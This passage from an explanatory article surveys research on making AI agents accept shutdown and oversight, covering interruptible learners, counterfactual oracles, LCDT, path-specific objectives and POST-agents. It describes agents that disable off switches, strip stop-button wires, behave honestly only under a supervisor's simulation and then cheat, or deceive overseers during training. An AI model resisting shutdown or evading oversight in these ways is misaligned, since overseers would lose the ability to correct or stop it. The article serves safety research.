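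In one of their examples, an agent can earn 0.9 points a step by staying where it is, or 1 point a step by moving on to a second state. People can interrupt it only in the second state, and an interrupted step earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and, without interruptions, moving on is worth 2. If people interrupt the agent at least half the time, moving on is worth less than 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account will therefore learn to stay where people can't interrupt it.

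Whether this happens depends on a small detail of the learning rule. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate of future reward, Q(s, a), towards

r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning updates its estimate of an action's value toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. If people force the agent to take a worse action next, that doesn't lower the estimate. A similar method called Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually comes next, so the interruption does lower the estimate. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning ends up acting as if nobody will interrupt it again, that Sarsa may not, and that a small change to Sarsa fixes this.

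They also prove a version of the result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This is strong evidence against the idea that intelligence alone must produce resistance. But the agent follows a learning rule that its designers fixed, so the proof doesn't cover a system that develops its own way of reasoning during training.

The guarantee also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, including states where people want to interrupt it, so it can't obey every interruption from the start. In one schedule that satisfies the proof for Q-learning, the agent ignores a fraction c/log t of interruptions at step t, which for c = 1 is still about 7% after a million steps. A smaller c makes the agent more obedient but gives it less experience of the states where people interrupt it. SI's designers face the same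 problem when they want to know how the machines respond while the button is down.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested four learning methods in two small grid worlds. In one world, the agent could disable an off switch that might otherwise stop it from reaching its goal. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small immediate reward, but many of its movements then became random.

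| Method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Sarsa, using the agent's intended next action | no | yes |
| Sarsa, using the action actually taken | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | yes | no |

Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most reward. The methods that leave the switch alone do so because they ignore anything that overrides their actions, so they also don't learn to avoid damaging themselves.

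Langlois and Everitt note that designers can get the right behaviour in both worlds by choosing what to record. If the record contains the movement the drunk agent intended, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid whisky. SI's record, by contrast, has to show the null action that the core sent after a press. If an engineer recorded the planner's intended action instead, L would learn that the machines stop responding when the button is down, and SI would again have a reason to disable the button.

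A third experiment tested oversight of an agent that could do a task honestly for 2 points or exploit a flaw in the reward for 3. A supervisor first ran the agent's policy in a simulation. If the agent cheated there, the supervisor forced it to abort the real task, with a 3-point penalty. The Q-learning agent tried to cheat in both the simulation and the real task, and was caught. Evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved honestly in the simulation and cheated in the real task in all 100 training runs. So even a small, simple learner can evade a safeguard if the training method just selects for reward, while Q-learning keeps ignoring the safeguard even though it loses points as a result.

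Developers often train language models with *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the model directly towards behaviour that earns more reward. Orseau and Armstrong left the question open for the family that includes these methods. A typical language-model agent also has no separate L, since the same network predicts what will happen and chooses what to do.

In principle, a designer could use the language model only as a predictor. A program would describe a state and a proposed action to the model, the model would predict what follows, and an ordinary search procedure would choose the action. The model would need careful testing for the errors described above, because it was trained on a lot of text about what stop buttons do and how agents usually behave. The agent might also become less capable, since language-model agents get much of their ability from the model's reasoning about what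 to do next.

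## Which other designs make an agent disregard some of its own effects?

An *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions about the future, can still change the world because people act on its answers. If its designers reward it for answers that come true, it has an incentive to give self-fulfilling ones. Holtman's 2021 paper includes an oracle without this incentive, and other researchers have designed agents that disregard other kinds of effect. The designs differ in which causal link they cut and in whether they cut it during planning or during training.

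### A forecast that nobody reads

Suppose someone asks an oracle whether a bank will fail this month, and the oracle can answer only yes or no. A published forecast of failure would make depositors rush to withdraw their money.

| Answer | Chance it comes true if people read it | Chance it comes true if they see a blank screen |
|---|---|---|
| "The bank will fail" | 99% | 5% |
| "The bank will survive" | 96% | 95% |

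An oracle that plans with an accurate model forecasts that the bank will fail, because that forecast has a 99% chance of being correct, compared with 96% for a forecast of survival. Its forecast ruins a bank that would probably have survived.

The only action available to Holtman's *counterfactual planning oracle* is to display an answer on a screen. In its planning world, people always see a blank screen. For a question about the state of the world two steps ahead, the reward is

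R(a_0, s_2) = qual(a_0, ques(s)(s_2))

Here ques(s) is the question people are asking now. Applying it to the later state s_2 gives the correct answer, and qual measures how well the oracle's answer a_0 matches it. The oracle's answer affects the score but not the bank, so the oracle compares the figures in the last column and forecasts that the bank will survive. In terms of the path-to-value rule, the bank is no longer downstream of the decision.

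The oracle has no reason to cause or avoid a bank run. If the bank has hidden losses and would fail anyway with 90% probability, the oracle forecasts failure, and publishing that forecast could bring the run forward. If only a regulator reads the forecast, the regulator may rescue the bank and make the forecast wrong, which is what Holtman wants a warning to do.

The drawback is that the answers describe a world where nobody reads them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that this is the wrong world, since anyone who asks a question already knows they will read the answer. The error can be large. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, who proposed the original counterfactual oracle, tested one in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) by having it forecast company profits. When people saw a forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise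 have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 and the oracle forecast 6, the company earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The oracle's error approached zero when nobody saw its answers, but not when they were public.

A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, because 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The 2026 paper favors forecasts like this, which remain correct after people read them, but a situation usually has several. For the bank, a published 3% chance of failure might be correct, and so might a published 98%, so whoever chooses between them is also deciding whether there will be a run.

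The blank screen also creates a learning problem. L has to predict how people react to a blank screen, but the real screen always shows an answer. Armstrong and O'Rorke solve this with random *erasure events*, in which nobody sees the answer. Holtman treats these as a kind of exploration. The erasures provide the missing evidence, but sometimes people will miss a warning they needed.

Holtman also suggests learning from occasions when people asked the oracle about something else, because depositors learn as little about the bank from an answer about the wheat harvest as from a blank screen. But depositors who are used to getting an answer may take a blank screen as bad news. If L predicts that a blank screen would itself start a run, the oracle will forecast that the bank will fail.

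People who see a blank screen might also consult a second oracle, which would make the first oracle's answers harder to interpret. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes that the imagined world probably has to contain no powerful AI systems. But the further a scenario is from reality, the harder it is to predict. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that if a scenario contradicts the AI's training data outright, any probability could seem valid.

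### Ignoring other decision makers

The oracle's planning world cuts the first link in the chain from an answer to people's decisions. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, by Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger (2021), proposes cutting the last link instead. It modifies causal decision theory (CDT), under which an agent chooses the action with the best predicted effects. An agent that follows LCDT, or "lonely" CDT, assumes that its action can't affect anyone else's decisions or its own later ones, though it can still expect to affect everything else.

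The agent predicts those decisions using a fixed *prior*, a set of probabilities for its own present action. It expects other people to respond to what it would probably do, regardless of what it actually does.

LCDT is meant to prevent deception, which is useful only if it changes somebody's decision. In one of Shimi and Hubinger's test problems, an agent can't tell whether it is still in training, where an overseer is watching, or already in use. Misbehaving earns it 1 point in training and 4 points in use, and ends the run either way. An ordinary agent may have a reason to behave well in training so that it can misbehave later. An LCDT agent assumes its behavior can't influence the overseer, so it misbehaves in training, where people can catch it. LCDT therefore makes a bad goal easier to detect, though it doesn't correct the goal.

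In a comment on the post, Holtman pointed out that this is a form of counterfactual planning where the planning world is a reasonably accurate model with some links cut. The agent cuts these links only when choosing an action, so it can still learn how people really respond.

An agent can interfere with people without influencing their decisions. Another commenter gave the example of an agent that predicts which of two buttons you'll press and secretly swaps what the buttons do. Similarly, if a stop button cuts a factory's power, an LCDT agent has no reason to talk anyone out of pressing it, but it may have a reason to disconnect the button's wire.

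The cuts also have drawbacks. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that an LCDT agent can't ask a person to open a door, because it expects the request to make no difference. Holtman notes that if people award the points themselves, every policy scores the same in the planning world, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them. The agent also needs a model that labels the decision makers. If the model represents a person as a set of mechanisms, none of which counts as an agent, there is no link to cut and nothing stops the agent from deceiving that person.

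Holtman expects LCDT to leave an agent with "a hugely impaired planning ability" on tasks that take several steps. Suppose a factory can make 10 paperclips a step, or spend one step making a mould and then produce 30 in the next. An ordinary planner makes the mould, because that yields 30 paperclips over the two steps instead of 20. The LCDT agent assumes that its later self will reach for the mould with some fixed probability q, whether or not the mould exists. It therefore expects making the mould to gain 30q paperclips in the second step and lose 10 in the first, so it makes the mould only if q is above 1/3. An agent that has never had a mould might well set q near zero. Its real later self would see the mould and use it, but the planning world leaves out that response.

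Shimi and Hubinger don't specify where the prior comes from. If the agent assumes it will do nothing after the present step, it never starts a long plan, but if it assumes it will carry on much as it does now, it starts some long plans.

The planning world can also be inconsistent. In a commenter's example, an LCDT agent burns somebody's kite and then predicts, with 80% confidence, that the owner is still flying it. Such an agent might delete itself to free up disk space, since it assumes its later self will act the same way whether or not it is deleted. Holtman answered that a model like this always produces a score, though the score may be strange. His own agents distort the world less, because their planning worlds change only the software in the compute core. Hubinger accepted the strangeness because he had in mind systems that imitate people, rather than agents that carry out long plans.

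### Leaving a delicate part of the world alone

An agent often needs to affect people in some ways but not in others. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let designers choose which part of the world to protect. They call a part *delicate* if it's hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. People's political beliefs may be an example.

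Another design trains the agent to disregard its effects on a delicate part of the world. The trainers score each action by the reward it would bring if that part developed as it would have under some default action, so the agent gets no credit for anything it achieves by changing that part. Scoring the future with the current reward function, as the input terminal agent ITC does, is a special case in which the delicate part is the reward function.

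In the first experiment, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. A standard agent pushes the person in and earns 10 points. For the new agent, the trainers calculate the reward as though the person stays on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path for 1 point.

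When Farquhar and colleagues made one action in ten random, the agent sometimes knocked the person in by accident and then took the short path. They wanted the agent to adapt like this to changes it didn't seek. But an agent trained this way would have no reason to pull the person out.

Their second experiment simulated a service that recommends articles. Readers become more interested in the topics they see, so a system trained for clicks gradually pushes them toward predictable tastes. The researchers treated readers' preferences as delicate but let the system build loyalty to the service. Three versions of the method slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and each added less than 15% to training time.

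None of them stopped the drift, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) therefore defines an incentive to influence people more broadly, to include influence that others would call an accidental side effect of training.

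When effects unfold over more than one step, trainers generally can't tell from experiments alone how much of the reward came through the delicate part, so they need a simulator or further assumptions.

The training method *MONA* (2025) makes an agent disregard the later effects of its actions, rather than its effects on one part of the world. It trains each action on its immediate reward and an approval score, and the paper proves that the agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards. Any multi-step plan has to come from whoever gives the approval.

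### Ignoring when shutdown comes

Designers can also apply a path-specific objective to shutdown. *Human Control* (2023) describes *causal indifference*, in which an agent plans both for receiving a shutdown instruction and for not receiving one, but disregards its influence on which happens. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025, revised January 2026), Thornley aims for similar behaviour by shaping the agent's preferences.

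Thornley calls a possible life of the agent a *trajectory*, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A POST-agent may prefer a ten-step life with more paperclips to a ten-step life with fewer, but it has no preference between a two-step life and a ten-step one, which in Thornley's usage means it chooses between them at random.

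In practice, a POST-agent chooses between gambles in which shutdown could come early or late whatever it does. It won't give anything up to make a later shutdown more likely, so it wouldn't resist shutdown half the time. Thornley compares this to a wheel that picks your ice cream flavour. If you have no preference between the flavours, you won't pay a dollar to bias the wheel.

With some further conditions, Thornley proves a stronger result. The agent chooses X over Y whenever

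Σ u_i(X_i) > Σ u_i(Y_i)

where u_i(X_i) is the expected utility of X if shutdown comes after i steps. An ordinary maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length, but the POST-agent leaves those probabilities out.

In the factory that makes 10 paperclips a step, suppose shutdown comes after either step 2 or step 10. Disabling the button takes up step 1.

| | Shutdown after step 2 | Shutdown after step 10 | Sum |
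|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Disable the button | 10 | 90 | 100 |

If disabling the button reduces the chance of early shutdown from 99% to 1%, an ordinary maximiser expects 89.2 paperclips from disabling it and 20.8 from leaving it alone, so it disables the button. The POST-agent scores disabling the button at 100 and leaving it alone at 120, so it leaves it alone. The safety interlock agent, SI, also leaves the button alone, but its planning world contains only the ten-step life.

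A POST-agent can know that disabling the button would keep it running. Thornley considers this safer than instilling a false belief, because the agent might later discover that the belief is false, or the belief might distort its other beliefs. This advantage is smaller when compared with Holtman's agents, because their learning system doesn't have to believe the falsehood in the planning world.

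To train a POST-agent, people lower its reward when it keeps choosing lives of the same length, and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices. It then learns to vary the length at random. Thornley reports that this worked in simple reinforcement learning agents. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to language models.

The main drawback of a POST-agent is recklessness. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it isn't shut down at the next step, it earns another $100. Stealing raises the chance of shutdown from 1% to 99%, which lowers the expected total from $100 to $3. The POST-agent steals anyway, because stealing earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft. Thorstad argues more generally that technical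 solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and that this may not be worthwhile if agents wouldn't resist shutdown much anyway.

The agent may also "manage the news". Suppose it will soon learn whether it can earn an extra $3, and it can first build a robot that prevents shutdown only if the news is good. In Thornley's figures, the agent gets $2 if it is shut down early, with or without the robot. But the robot makes good news more common among the cases where the agent survives, which raises the average payoff in those cases from $2.50 to about $3.33. If the robot is cheap enough, the agent builds it. This resembles Yudkowsky's perpetual motion example, and Thornley expects such arrangements to be rare because of their cost.

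### Preparing for shutdown and keeping the button

Thornley criticises Holtman's 2020 agent for neglecting its shutdown mechanism and for investing in a future it is unlikely to have. A POST-agent takes early shutdown into account, so it can prepare for it.

SI lights the furnace, which adds one paperclip per step but loses 1,000 points if an early stop leaves it unattended. The POST-agent also counts the two-step run, where lighting the furnace is worth 22 − 1,000 = −978, so it doesn't light it. The POST-agent makes this choice only if its reward function counts what happens after it stops.

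Whether the agent invests depends on how much weight it gives each possible run length. Suppose a machine costs 5 paperclips and adds 8 if the factory runs for all ten steps. The agent buys it if early shutdown has less than 3/8 of the total weight. People can set these weights in training, but an agent trained to give early shutdown a weight of 10% will buy the machine even when shutdown tomorrow is almost certain. So POST-agency only partly fixes the wasteful investment that Thornley criticises.

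It does even less to protect the button. If stripping the button's wires yields one extra paperclip, the POST-agent compares 21 paperclips with 20 for the short life and 101 with 100 for the long one, so it strips them, as SI would. It ignores that stripping them makes the short life much less likely. If repairing a broken button means making one fewer paperclip, the agent leaves it broken for the same reason.

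Thornley discusses a related case, in which an agent builds its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that happens to be the best site. He calls this accidental resistance and recommends having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it's unlikely to block them all by chance. Backups help less if every shutdown device contains metal the agent can use. POST-agency isn't designed to make agents repair their safety measures, so a POST-agent would need a separate reward for upkeep, as SI does.
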